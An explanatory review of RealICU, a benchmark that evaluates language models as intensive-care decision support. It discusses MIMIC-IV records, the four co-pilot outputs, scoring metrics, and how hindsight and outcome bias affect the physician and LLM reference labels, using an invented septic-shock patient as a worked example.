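# Evaluating Language Models as Decision Support in Intensive Care: Patient Status, Acute Problems, Recommended Actions and Actions to Avoid

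## Intensive care decisions and the four things a co-pilot must do

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the part of a hospital for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. *What is an intensive care unit?*, a 2017 task force report by Marshall, Bosco and colleagues for the field's world federation, lists what an ICU offers beyond an ordinary ward: specialised medical and nursing care, closer monitoring, and several kinds of organ support. A ventilator breathes for the patient, a dialysis machine filters the blood, and an infusion of norepinephrine (a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels) maintains blood pressure. An ICU co-pilot is software that reads a patient's record as it is updated and advises the clinicians, who make the decisions.

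The patient's record grows fast. Monitors produce vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Nurses chart these along with urine output, depth of sedation and ventilator settings. The laboratory sends blood results, infusion pumps and prescriptions record drug doses, and doctors and radiologists write notes. *Quantifying the volume of documented clinical information in critical illness* (Manor-Shulman, Beyene and colleagues, 2008) reports a median of 1,348 documented items per patient per day in a children's ICU between 2000 and 2005, with the daily volume rising by 26% over those six years. *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (2018) found that nurses made 633 to 689 manual entries per 12-hour ICU shift, excluding device data. Much of this information is spread across different applications, devices and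 pieces of paper, according to *Requirements for a Bespoke Intensive Care Unit Dashboard*, an interview study from the COVID-19 pandemic. The same study reports that a complex patient receives 80 to 200 interventions a day and that one member of staff may be responsible for up to ten patients.

Doctors reassess the same patient repeatedly because a judgement made two hours ago may no longer hold. Both the illness and the effects of treatment change over time. Fluid that rescued the blood pressure in the morning can be filling the lungs by the afternoon. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analysed hospital stays in which recorded clinical actions were 22.3 minutes apart on average. Waiting for complete information is in effect a decision not to act yet.

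### The software and the records it reads

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers a prompt by predicting one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, warn ICU clinicians that the output reflects statistical association rather than verified fact, so a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work in several steps, for instance by searching a record or keeping notes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

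ICU benchmarks often use MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people treated between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Researchers get access after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. The database holds timestamped records of bedside charting, infusions, urine and other outputs, laboratory values, prescriptions and periods of mechanical ventilation. Its developers shift each patient's dates into the future by a random offset but keep the intervals intact, so a potassium result that arrived four hours after a drug still does so in the data.

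Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the dataset's free-text notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports. It lacks the daily progress notes in which a doctor would record why a treatment changed, so a model has to infer the reasoning from the doses. Shen and colleagues report a base of 73,181 ICU stays, which exactly matches the size of MIMIC-IV version 2.2, and that version ends in 2019. The care in RealICU is therefore very likely at least seven years old, although the physicians' judgements of it and the models that read it are recent.

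### Four outputs

Shen and colleagues consulted more than 30 board-certified clinicians about what a useful ICU co-pilot would have to do. Four tasks came out of those talks:

- *Patient status*: say whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating relative to recent hours.
- *Acute problems*: name the present problems and imminent risks that need active management now.
- *Recommended actions*: propose interventions likely to benefit the patient within the next hour. ICU physicians recommended the one-hour limit, which keeps the task to immediate treatment and leaves out longer-term planning.
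- *Red-flag actions*: warn against actions that a reasonable clinician might consider but which would harm this patient now.

Each answer must cite particular events in the record that support it. The list of needs is informed expert opinion, and the paper doesn't report how many of the clinicians consulted named each one. Five of those clinicians later wrote the reference answers, so the group overlaps with the judges. The list is still sensible, and an example shows why one output cannot replace another.

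The following patient and answers are invented. A 67-year-old man weighing 80 kg is 14 hours into his stay with pneumonia and septic shock, in which an infection drives the blood pressure dangerously low. Over the last four hours, the nurses have raised his norepinephrine from 0.1 to 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute to keep his blood pressure the same. His urine output has dropped from 50 to 10 ml an hour. His lactate, a blood marker that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, has gone from 2.5 to 4.5 mmol/L. He has already received five litres of fluid, he now needs 70% oxygen from the ventilator, up from 40%, and his latest chest X-ray report describes fluid in both lungs.

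| Output | Answer for the invented patient | Evidence in his record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient status | Deteriorating | Norepinephrine tripled, lactate up, urine down |
| Acute problems | Worsening septic shock; acute kidney injury; fluid in the lungs with falling oxygenation | The same trends, plus oxygen setting and X-ray report |
| Recommended actions | Add vasopressin, a second vasopressor; scan the heart with ultrasound at the bedside; repeat potassium and blood gases | Norepinephrine dose still rising; cause of the decline unclear; kidneys failing |
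| Red-flag actions | Another litre of intravenous fluid; gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys | Five litres already given, wet lungs; urine at 10 ml an hour |

Fluid is the standard first treatment for septic shock, and falling urine output is a common reason to give more. A litre in the first hour may well have been right. At hour 14, a litre is on the red-flag list because of the state of his lungs, even though his diagnosis hasn't changed.

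The tasks also differ in how much harm an error can do. A doctor can check a wrong status label against the monitor in seconds, but cannot take back a drug that is already in the bloodstream. Devanand and colleagues sort ICU uses of language models into three tiers according to how much harm a mistake could do, whether it could be reversed and how much clinical judgement safe use requires. They put ward-round summaries in the middle tier, and drug dosing, ventilator settings and autonomous treatment recommendations in the top tier, which they would keep out of routine care. The tiers rest on the consensus of these six Australian clinicians and informatics specialists, and no trial has tested them.

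### What earlier tests measured

An examination is the quickest way to test a model's medical knowledge. In October 2024, Workum, Volkers and colleagues gave five models 1,181 multiple-choice questions at the level of the European Diploma in Intensive Care for *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models* (2025). Of these questions, 880 asked for the best of four options and 301 consisted of true-or-false statements. GPT-4o answered 93.3% correctly, Mistral Large 87.9%, Llama 3.1 70B 87.5%, GPT-4o-mini 83.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo 72.7%. Random guessing would have scored 41.5%.

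On a separate practice examination of 77 questions, GPT-4o scored 89.0%, while 350 physicians averaged 61.9%. Most of those physicians were preparing for the diploma, so the result does not show how GPT-4o compares with experienced specialists. Workum and colleagues also asked 100 questions ten times each. Mistral Large answered all of them consistently, but 19% of its consistent answers were wrong, so asking such a model again would not expose the mistake.

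Newer models have replaced all five and do about as well on a comparable exam. Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, tested five later models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sessions of the Polish examination in anaesthesia and intensive care. The models scored between 79.2% and 93.3%. On questions that fewer than half of the human candidates answered correctly, their accuracy fell to 66.3%.

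The writer of an examination question has already selected the relevant facts, so the model does not have to notice, among 1,300 entries, that the urine output has halved. The question has one right answer, which would still be right two hours later. Scoring also treats all wrong answers alike, whether they would be harmless or fatal at the bedside. Workum and colleagues state that they did not test open-ended clinical reasoning.

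Models score lower on real patient records than on examinations. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 184 patients from an emergency ICU in Shenzhen and asked for the main diagnosis. Even with data from the complete stay, GPT-5.1 was right for 59.2% of patients and the best model, a specialised one called Qiyuan, for 64.1%. Part of the gap from the examination scores comes from the format, because the models had to answer in free text rather than choose from options. The two studies also had no models in common, so difficulty with real data probably does not explain the whole gap. A main diagnosis also covers the whole stay, so it does not settle what to do at a particular point during it.

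The other established kind of test has a model predict a single endpoint. The model reads part of a patient's stay and estimates the chance that the patient will die, go into septic shock or develop acute kidney injury, and researchers then check the record to see whether it happened. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*, for example, uses death as the endpoint. Language models are also tested this way. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, reviews 41 studies up to August 2025. In one, ChatGPT predicts death from sepsis, and in another it predicts which patients on high-flow oxygen will need a breathing tube.

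Endpoints are attractive because nobody needs to pay a physician to write the reference answers, but they measure something narrow. A doctor cannot tell from a 60% risk of death which problem is driving the risk, let alone whether fluid would help or harm. Treatment can also make a correct warning look wrong. If a model warns of kidney injury and the team prevents it, the record shows no kidney injury and the warning counts as a false alarm.

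Shen and colleagues point to some newer benchmarks that fall between these two extremes. In AgentClinic and VivaBench, a model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. In MedAgentBench, it completes set tasks inside an electronic health record. None of them follows one ICU patient through days of changing decisions.

### RealICU in outline

Shen and colleagues tried to do that with RealICU, published in May 2026. It uses 94 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, each from a different patient. They balanced the sample by outcome and by length of stay (shorter or longer than 96 hours), which makes it a harder group than a typical unit would see. For comparison, 11.6% of ICU stays in version 2.2 of the full database belonged to patients who died in hospital.

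Each stay is divided into 30-minute windows, because about 80% of recorded actions follow the previous one within that time. The number of entries per window varies widely. One window, from a woman with a brain haemorrhage, has 68 entries. Another, from a patient with a congenital heart condition, has four, three of which seem to record the same 300 ml of water.

At each window, the model is given only what the record contained up to that moment. The reference answers come from physicians or from a language model called Oracle, both of which had access to the whole stay. Physicians labelled the 930 windows in RealICU-Gold, about ten per stay, and Oracle labelled the 11,862 windows in RealICU-Scale. Four-fifths of the sampling for Gold was from windows in which at least half the entries were actions, so Gold leans towards busy moments. In the main evaluation, models report the patient's status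 and problems and recommend actions. They are not scored on red-flag lists of their own, but their recommendations are checked against the reference red flags.

The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B, all since superseded. Each received the record in four ways:

- *Full record*: the model reads everything from the start of the record up to the present window.
- *Current window*: it reads the present half hour and nothing else.
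- *Retrieved windows*: a search program uses text similarity to select five windows from the record for the model to read.
- *Structured memory*: ICU-Evo, an agent that Shen and colleagues built, keeps organised and regularly updated notes on the stay, and the model answers from those.

With Qwen3-235B on RealICU-Scale, each prediction used an average of about 36,600 input tokens with the full record, 21,400 with structured memory and 2,100 with the current window. Shen and colleagues did not run the full record through Gemini and GPT on this larger set because of the cost.

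### Reading the scores

The model may list up to five acute problems and up to five recommended actions, both in free text. For each list, Hit@5 is 1 if at least one entry matches an item on the reference list and 0 otherwise. Recall@5 is the share of the reference list that the entries cover. Both scores are then averaged over many windows.

The invented patient's reference list has three acute problems: septic shock, kidney injury and fluid in the lungs. A model that answers septic shock, anaemia, delirium, high blood sugar and constipation matches only the first, so its Recall@5 for this window is one third. A second model that names all three problems has a Recall@5 of 1. Both models get a Hit@5 of 1, even though the first missed the kidney injury and the fluid in the lungs. Recall@5 has a low ceiling when the reference list is long. Some windows in RealICU list twelve or more recommended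 actions, and five answers that match one action each can cover at most 5 of 12, or 42%.

Accuracy, the share of windows given the right label, can be a misleading score for patient status because one of the three labels is much more common than the others. Physicians labelled 63.0% of the windows in RealICU-Gold stable, 22.4% deteriorating and 14.6% improving, so a program that always answered "stable" would be right 63% of the time without using the patient's record.

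Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each label, precision is the share of the program's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of the true cases it found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. The program that always prints "stable" has a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1 on stable windows, for an F1 of 0.77. It finds no deteriorating or improving windows, so its F1 for each of those labels is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three scores, about 0.26, and it counts the rare labels as much as the common one. Equal weighting suits an ICU because the windows this program misses include every patient who is getting worse.

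## Reference answers: what was done, what was right and what could be known

Every score described so far compares a model's answer with a reference answer, and in an ICU there is more than one candidate for that role. Take the invented man with septic shock again, 14 hours into his stay. Suppose that his doctors started ceftriaxone, a common antibiotic, when he arrived, and that at hour 14 they carry on with it. At hour 30 the laboratory reports that the bacterium in his blood is resistant to ceftriaxone. There are now three candidates for the right antibiotic at hour 14:

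- *The recorded action*: ceftriaxone, because that is what the team gave.
- *The best action in hindsight*: meropenem, a broader antibiotic that would have killed this bacterium.
- *The best action given what the team could know*: open to argument. His worsening shock was a reason to suspect that the ceftriaxone wasn't working, and many doctors would have switched. Others would first have looked for an undrained pocket of infection or a failing heart. Nobody could have named the resistant bacterium.

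A model that recommends ceftriaxone at hour 14 matches the recorded action but is wrong in hindsight. The three standards also differ in how much work they require. Recorded actions are already in the database. Hindsight labels, which RealICU uses, take physicians' time. Labels based on what was knowable at the time take more work, because someone has to hide the rest of the stay from the physicians who write them.

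### The case against copying the record

Shen and colleagues reject recorded actions as reference answers. Their argument has four steps:

1. ICU clinicians act under time pressure and see only part of what is happening inside the patient.
2. A recorded action therefore reflects what the team believed was best, which may differ from what was best.
3. Someone who reviews the whole stay can often tell which action would have been better.
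4. A benchmark that treats recorded actions as correct therefore rewards a model for imitating clinicians, mistakes included, and marks it down for better advice.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. How much the conclusion matters depends on how often the recorded action differs from the best one. In RealICU, physicians rated 2,196 recorded actions and judged 72.45% best practice, 22.36% acceptable and 5.19% potentially harmful. The potentially harmful actions, about 114 in total, fell in 93 of the 930 windows (10.0%).

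Shen and colleagues present these numbers as evidence against the record, but they are also evidence that about 95% of recorded actions were at least acceptable. RealICU relies on this, since its list of recommended actions consists of the recorded actions the physicians approved plus any they thought were missing. The 10% figure also needs some care, because it describes mostly busy windows, which the sampling favoured, and comes from reviewers who knew how each stay ended.

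The record is an incomplete reference answer because it contains only the course that the team took. A model scored against it gets no credit for proposing another course that would have served the patient equally well, or a treatment that nobody thought of.

One way to grade recorded care without hindsight is to compare it with treatment guidelines that existed before the patient arrived. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, did this for the drug orders of 355 emergency admissions. Averaged over each patient's categories of drug, 81.4% of the documented first-day decisions followed the guidelines, compared with 88.2% for the agent they tested. A doctor can have a good reason to depart from a guideline, so the other 18.6% are not all mistakes, and certainly not all harmful. Still, if a benchmark had used those first-day orders as the correct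 answers, the agent would have lost marks for some of the orders in which it followed the guideline and the hospital did not.

Many studies treat doctors' decisions as the correct answers. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash standardised summaries of 398 ICU patients and asked whether each patient could leave the unit. ChatGPT, which also had instructions based on discharge guidelines, matched the physicians' decisions for 87.2% of patients. Gemini, without those instructions, matched them for 66.3%.

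ChatGPT differed from the physicians on 51 patients. It would have kept 34 whom they discharged and discharged 17 whom they kept, and all 51 count as errors by the model. The physicians' decisions on the 34 have some outside support, because no discharged patient returned to the ICU within 24 hours. But one day is a short time, and a safe discharge doesn't prove that another night in the ICU would have been a mistake. The study offers no comparable check on whether any of the 17 could have left safely.

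Many of the 398 decisions were also easy. The group that stayed included patients who died in the unit, whose data came from the day before death. Of the 157 patients who stayed, 96 were on a ventilator, compared with none of the 241 who left. In a subgroup of borderline patients, who needed neither a ventilator nor drugs to support their circulation, ChatGPT's agreement with the physicians fell to 77.6%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.34. Turan and colleagues point out that clinicians vary a good deal in whom they discharge, so part of the disagreement may come from the reference standard. When a model and a doctor differ over a borderline patient, a study of this design cannot show which was right.

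### How five physicians labelled the windows

Shen and colleagues produced the RealICU-Gold labels as follows:

1. They picked windows according to action density, the number of action entries in a window divided by all its entries. Most came from the busy end, and the quieter fifth served as a control.
2. At least two of five senior ICU physicians labelled each window independently.
3. The physicians chose a patient status and listed the acute problems. They rated each recorded action, leaving out routine monitoring, and could add actions that the team should have taken. They listed red-flag actions separately.
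4. Shen and colleagues compared the physicians' labels and kept only those on which they agreed.

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Labels before the check | Labels kept | Oracle's F1 against the physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient status | 0.985 | 930 | 921 (99.0%) | 0.987 |
| Acute problems | 0.980 | 2,170 | 2,066 (95.2%) | 0.987 |
| Recommended actions | 0.826 | 2,328 | 2,198 (94.4%) | 0.895 |
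| Red-flag actions | 0.916 | 1,220 | 1,058 (86.7%) | 0.964 |

Shen and colleagues' counts are slightly inconsistent. They write that they dropped windows without agreement and had 930 left, but they also count 930 status labels before the check and 921 after it. Most likely they removed individual labels rather than whole windows, which would leave nine windows without a status label.

A bigger gap is that they call the agreement figures "inter-rater reliability" without naming the statistic. It could be the percentage of cases in which two physicians agreed, or a measure such as kappa that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For patient status, the choice hardly matters. Two physicians who picked the three labels at random, each as often as it occurs in Gold, would agree 47% of the time, so a raw agreement of 0.985 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.97.

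For actions, it matters a lot whether 0.826 is raw agreement or kappa. If it is raw agreement on the three ratings, kappa would be about 0.59, because 72% of actions were best practice and two physicians who rated at random in the observed proportions would agree 58% of the time. A kappa of 0.59 is middling agreement, on the task where a co-pilot's advice most directly affects the patient. If 0.826 is itself a kappa, agreement was very good.

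Dropping the disagreements makes the remaining labels more trustworthy and the benchmark easier. The labels that two ICU physicians could not agree on probably come from difficult moments, when a second opinion would be most useful. Red-flag actions lost the most labels (162, or 13.3%). If only one physician thought an action was dangerous, the label was dropped, and a model that recommends the action is not penalized.

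Even before the exclusions, these physicians agreed far more than reviewers of medical records usually do. In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, trained physicians reviewed 111 hospital deaths and judged whether better care could have prevented them. The reliability for two reviewers was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some difference is expected, because judging whether a death was preventable is harder than judging whether a patient is getting worse. But the 0.980 for acute problems is surprising, because two people who each write a list from scratch have to choose the same problems, at the same level of detail, to agree that closely.

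Both physicians could have reached such a figure much more easily by ticking or correcting entries in the same draft, written by a language model. The published protocol describes independent labelling but doesn't say whether there was a draft. The limited evidence is mixed. The physicians used the same three quality ratings as Oracle's prompt, and "before" and "kept" counts would be consistent with a shared list of items. But Shen and colleagues report that Oracle tended to write broad descriptions such as haemodynamic instability where the physicians named a specific complication such as ventilator-associated pneumonia. Physicians who had only approved Oracle's drafts would have kept more of its wording.

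If the physicians wrote their labels independently, Oracle's F1 of 0.987 shows that a model reached the same conclusions as experts. If they edited Oracle's drafts, the score mainly shows that they left most of the draft unchanged. Releasing each physician's labels as first entered, along with whatever was on the screen at the time, would show which happened.

### Oracle

Oracle is Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long prompt. For each window, it assesses four areas (circulation, breathing, kidneys and metabolism, and the nervous system) and combines them into one status label. It then lists the active problems, rates the recorded actions and writes the red flags. On RealICU-Gold, Oracle's F1 against the physicians' consensus was at least 0.895 on every task. Shen and colleagues use that result to justify Oracle's labels for RealICU-Scale.

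On all four tasks, Oracle's F1 is higher than the physicians' agreement with each other. The two columns probably measure different things, so this doesn't mean Oracle is a better judge than a physician. The most likely reason for the higher scores is that Oracle was tested only on labels that had passed the check for agreement. Its remaining errors on patient status were in cases on the border between stable and improving or between stable and deteriorating.

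The windows on which Shen and colleagues validated Oracle also differ from those it later labeled. The median Gold window comes 74.8 hours after ICU admission, and the median Scale window comes at 207.8 hours. Gold also consists mostly of busy windows. The evidence for Oracle is therefore strongest for the first days of a stay, when clinicians are doing a lot for the patient, and weaker for the long quiet stretches that make up much of Scale.

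Another worry is that Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the models under test. A model may find its own habits of judgement and wording easier to agree with. If that effect were large, Gemini should gain on its rivals when the labels come from Oracle instead of from physicians. The published tables allow a rough check, using the results with structured memory:

| Model | Status accuracy, physicians' labels | Status accuracy, Oracle's labels | Acute problems Hit@5, physicians' labels | Acute problems Hit@5, Oracle's labels |
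|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 51.9% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.2% | 43.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

GPT-5.4 gains twice as much as Gemini on status from the switch to Oracle's labels, but its lead over Gemini on acute problems shrinks by about two percentage points. These results show no sign of a large bias towards Gemini, although the two sets contain different windows, and that difference could easily mask a small bias. A second Oracle built on another company's model would be a cleaner test.

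### Judging a decision when the ending is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with short accounts of obscure historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked readers how likely each of several outcomes had been. Readers who had been told which outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than readers who had not. They still did so when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

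Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its outcome. Robert Caplan and colleagues tested it on 112 anaesthetists in 1991, using 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent, and each anaesthetist read one version. The anaesthetists rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the harm was permanent.

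Like Caplan's anaesthetists, RealICU's physicians knew the outcome of the care they were judging. When they decided whether giving a drug on day three had been potentially harmful, they knew whether the patient had died. The 5.19% figure could therefore be too high. Knowing that a patient survived could have the opposite effect, making risky treatments look better than they were.

Oracle's prompt addresses this objection. It warns against confusing the outcome with the quality of care and notes that a patient who later dies may be stable or improving now. It also tells Oracle to judge actions by what the context reveals, not against "impossible foresight", and to note in its explanation when an action was reasonable at the time and only later information revealed a missed diagnosis. Yet the prompt also tells Oracle to consider, among other things, "the eventual outcome known to you" when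 judging whether each action was appropriate, which is in tension with the instruction against foresight. Shen and colleagues print no equivalent instructions for the physicians.

Fischhoff's readers could not ignore the outcome when asked to. Language models may be better or worse at this. Caplan's design would test it by giving Oracle the same window with two different outcomes and counting how many labels change. Shen and colleagues report no such test.

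Shen and colleagues scored each of Oracle's status labels as −1 for deteriorating, 0 for stable or 1 for improving, and averaged the scores over the course of the stays. Patients who died had lower averages than survivors from admission onwards, and their average dropped sharply in the last fifth of the stay. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are coherent. The final drop is expected, but the early difference is harder to interpret, because status describes direction and a patient who will die in two weeks may not be getting worse on the first day. Perhaps these patients were already declining, but Oracle had information about which of them would die, and outcome bias would produce the same pattern.

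The formal definition of the tasks offers some protection against hindsight, because the evidence cited for a label must come from events up to the present window. A physician couldn't justify "resistant infection" at hour 14 by citing a laboratory report from hour 30. Oracle's prompt is looser, instructing it to use the full trajectory and to tie each risk to "specific trajectory evidence", which can include later events. Even when all the cited evidence is early, knowing the outcome can influence which of 1,300 early entries looks significant.

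Hindsight helps answer some questions. The report from hour 30 is the best available evidence of what was infecting the man at hour 14, and a reviewer who ignored it would write a worse account of his illness. An action can also be harmful even if nobody could have foreseen the harm. But a label written with that knowledge causes problems when it is used to test what a model should have worked out at hour 14. A model that misses the resistant bacterium has given advice that would have failed this patient, though it may not have reasoned badly.

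### Hindsight in the case instead of the answer

Hindsight can also get into the material that the model reads. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) audits methods for turning hospital records into tests of diagnosis and measures how much hindsight they let in. Such tests usually describe the patient from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. When the model orders an examination that the patient never had, another program makes up a result, often with the final diagnosis in its instructions.

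Builders of these benchmarks have worried mostly about the simulated results. Using 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, Zhu and colleagues found little reason for this concern. When five programs that simulate laboratory results were told the diagnosis, the diagnostic signal in those results changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The description of the patient mattered far more. Zhu and colleagues had four language models choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same 1,053 patients, varying only the text:

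| Text that the models read | Correct diagnoses, average of four models |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of what was on record when the patient arrived | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of existing benchmarks | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts did not remove the differences. Rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so a smoother style does not explain them either. The choice of detail seems to reveal the diagnosis. Words such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut) point to the diagnosis without naming it, and a doctor who already knows the diagnosis may be more likely to write them down. The differences also appeared, slightly smaller, in 1,091 other patients.

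These figures are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra detail in the summaries may have been available at the bedside. MIMIC-IV has no note of what the patient told the doctor on arrival. Zhu and colleagues also ran six interactive agents on the different texts. The agents scored higher with the benchmark-style text, but their ranking barely changed, so a benchmark with this flaw can still be used to compare systems even if its absolute scores are inflated.

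RealICU mostly avoids this problem because its models read only timestamped entries, none later than the present window. Its reference answers were written with hindsight, however, which can make a model look worse than it is, whereas hindsight in the case makes it look better.

RealICU's base records include the full text of discharge summaries, which calls for a check. A summary from an earlier admission is legitimate history, but the summary of the current admission reveals how the stay ended. The rule about later entries keeps that summary from the tested models as long as its timestamp is right. Oracle and the physicians work under no such rule. If they read the summary, both had the hospital's own account of the case, and close agreement between them would be less impressive.

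### What the gap between agent and Oracle can show

With the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Oracle reaches an F1 of 0.987 on patient status and ICU-Evo reaches 0.365. Shen and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge isn't what holds current agents back, and that the weakness lies in how they integrate evidence over time. It is one of the paper's more interesting claims, and the comparison behind it has a hole:

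| | Sees only the record so far | Sees the whole stay |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Not tested | Wrote the reference labels |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 for patient status | 0.258 with the full record, 0.365 with ICU-Evo | 0.987 as Oracle |

Oracle has the same medical knowledge as the agent, so Shen and colleagues have good reason to say that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. But Oracle also has the later part of the patient's record. When the blood pressure dips at hour 14, Oracle can use the data from hour 16 to tell whether the dip was the start of a decline or the result of a nurse repositioning the patient. An agent has to guess, as a doctor would. The empty cell in the table would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing what happens next. If physicians who saw only the record so far scored 0.95 against the hindsight labels, the models would be reasoning badly. If they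 scored 0.5, much of the gap would come from uncertainty that no reader of the record could remove.

The bottom row gives some support to the paper's explanation. ICU-Evo and the full-record setup draw on the same past data, but accuracy on patient status is 45.9% with ICU-Evo and 29.8% with the full record. So how the evidence is presented to the model affects accuracy, and organising it better recovers part of the shortfall.

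The low accuracy also suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the errors. Always answering "stable" would score 63%, and a model that was merely unsure about the future could default to that answer. Gemini scores lower, so it must often report change where the physicians saw none, or decline to choose. The prompt allows a fourth answer, "insufficient data", which never appears among the published Gold labels. A model that sensibly chooses it when given half an hour of sparse entries would presumably be marked wrong.

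For actions, Oracle and the agents had different tasks. Oracle rated actions already in the record, whereas the agents had to propose actions after Shen and colleagues had removed the current window's recorded actions from their input. Recognising a sensible treatment is easier than proposing one. The red-flag scores are even less comparable. Oracle's 0.964 measures how well it lists actions to avoid, while the 0.300 that the paper compares it with is the share of ICU-Evo's recommendations that match such a list, so a low score on one wouldn't imply a low score on the other.

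Bao and colleagues ran the kind of control that RealICU lacks, though for a different task. Eight hours after a patient arrives in the emergency department, their agent chooses which parts of the patient's record to read and then estimates the chance of death within 7, 30 and 90 days. They gave three ICU clinicians 72 of the same cases, with every record available to the agent, and asked for their predictions. The median case had 124 records, of which the agent read about half.

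Bao and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which the agent tended to fail. It was wrong about 90-day survival in 33 of the 72 cases (46%), compared with 26% of all cases. In 20 of those 33, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong. Those 20 cases therefore seem hard to predict from the available data, and the other 13 are the better place to look for faults in the agent. A count of the agent's errors alone would not separate the two groups. After adjusting for the choice of cases, they found that the agent distinguished patients who died from those who survived about as well as the clinicians did.

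The study does not answer RealICU's question, because death is a recorded fact that needs no panel to label it, while "deteriorating" and "best practice" are judgements. Three clinicians are also a small sample, and someone reading a file cannot see what a doctor at the bedside can, such as the colour of the patient's skin.

The design could be applied to RealICU fairly easily. Physicians who had never seen these patients would read the record only up to a given window, then name the status, the problems and the next actions. Their answers would be scored against the existing labels in the same way as the models' answers. Bao's clinicians took a median of 3.4 minutes per prediction. A RealICU window would take longer, since physicians would have more to answer and the median window comes three days into the stay, but even at 15 minutes each, 100 windows would take a physician about 25 hours.

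## Patient status: direction of change, severity and risk

Patient status is the shortest of the four outputs, a single word for the direction in which the patient's condition has changed over recent hours. It is easy to confuse with how ill the patient is, how much life support the patient needs and how likely a bad event is, all of which hospitals and researchers already measure.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a severity score from 1996, assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain), for a total of 0 to 24. The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, keeps that structure but updates the cut-offs and includes newer forms of organ support such as high-flow nasal oxygen. An older score, APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), combines the worst values of 12 measurements from the first 24 hours with the patient's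 age and chronic illnesses. Doctors calculate APACHE II once, so it can't track change. The difference between successive SOFA scores shows the direction of change, but clinicians usually score the worst values of a whole day, which is too slow for a judgement every half hour.

Acuity is a less precise term. A research group at the University of Florida defines it by the use of life support. The group divides a stay into four-hour blocks and calls a patient unstable in any block that includes mechanical ventilation, vasopressors, continuous dialysis or a massive blood transfusion, and stable in all others.

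Risk describes what may happen to a patient in the future. According to The Hospitalist, the Epic Deterioration Index, a program built into a widely used American records system, estimates the chance that a ward patient will need an emergency team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die. A patient's risk can stay at the same high level for days.

### Hard cases

Suppose a woman has been on a ventilator, norepinephrine and dialysis for 12 hours, with no change in settings or blood results. Her SOFA score is very high and she is unstable under the Florida definition, but she is stable in RealICU's sense. A co-pilot that displays "stable" beside her name would be correct but could mislead a doctor who reads the word as "safe".

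The invented man with septic shock, by contrast, has had the same blood pressure for four hours, but only because the nurses tripled his norepinephrine. RealICU's prompt lists vasopressor requirements among the signs of circulation, so the right answer for him is "deteriorating". The other measures barely change. He was unstable by the Florida definition both before and after the increase. His circulation score on the original SOFA scale rises from 3 to 4 because his dose now exceeds 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but 4 is the maximum, so tripling the dose again wouldn't raise it.

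Now suppose that his lungs recover while his kidneys fail. If his SOFA score falls by one point for the lungs and rises by one for the kidneys, the total stays the same and hides two large changes. RealICU's prompt instructs the tested models to weigh circulation, breathing, kidneys and metabolism, and the nervous system by their importance for the particular patient. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't set the weights, so two good doctors could weigh the systems differently. The prompt also lists "conflicting signals" as a reason to answer "insufficient data", so a model could use the prompt to justify at least three different answers. Asking for a separate direction for each organ system would avoid this problem with little extra work, since the models already have to reason system by system.

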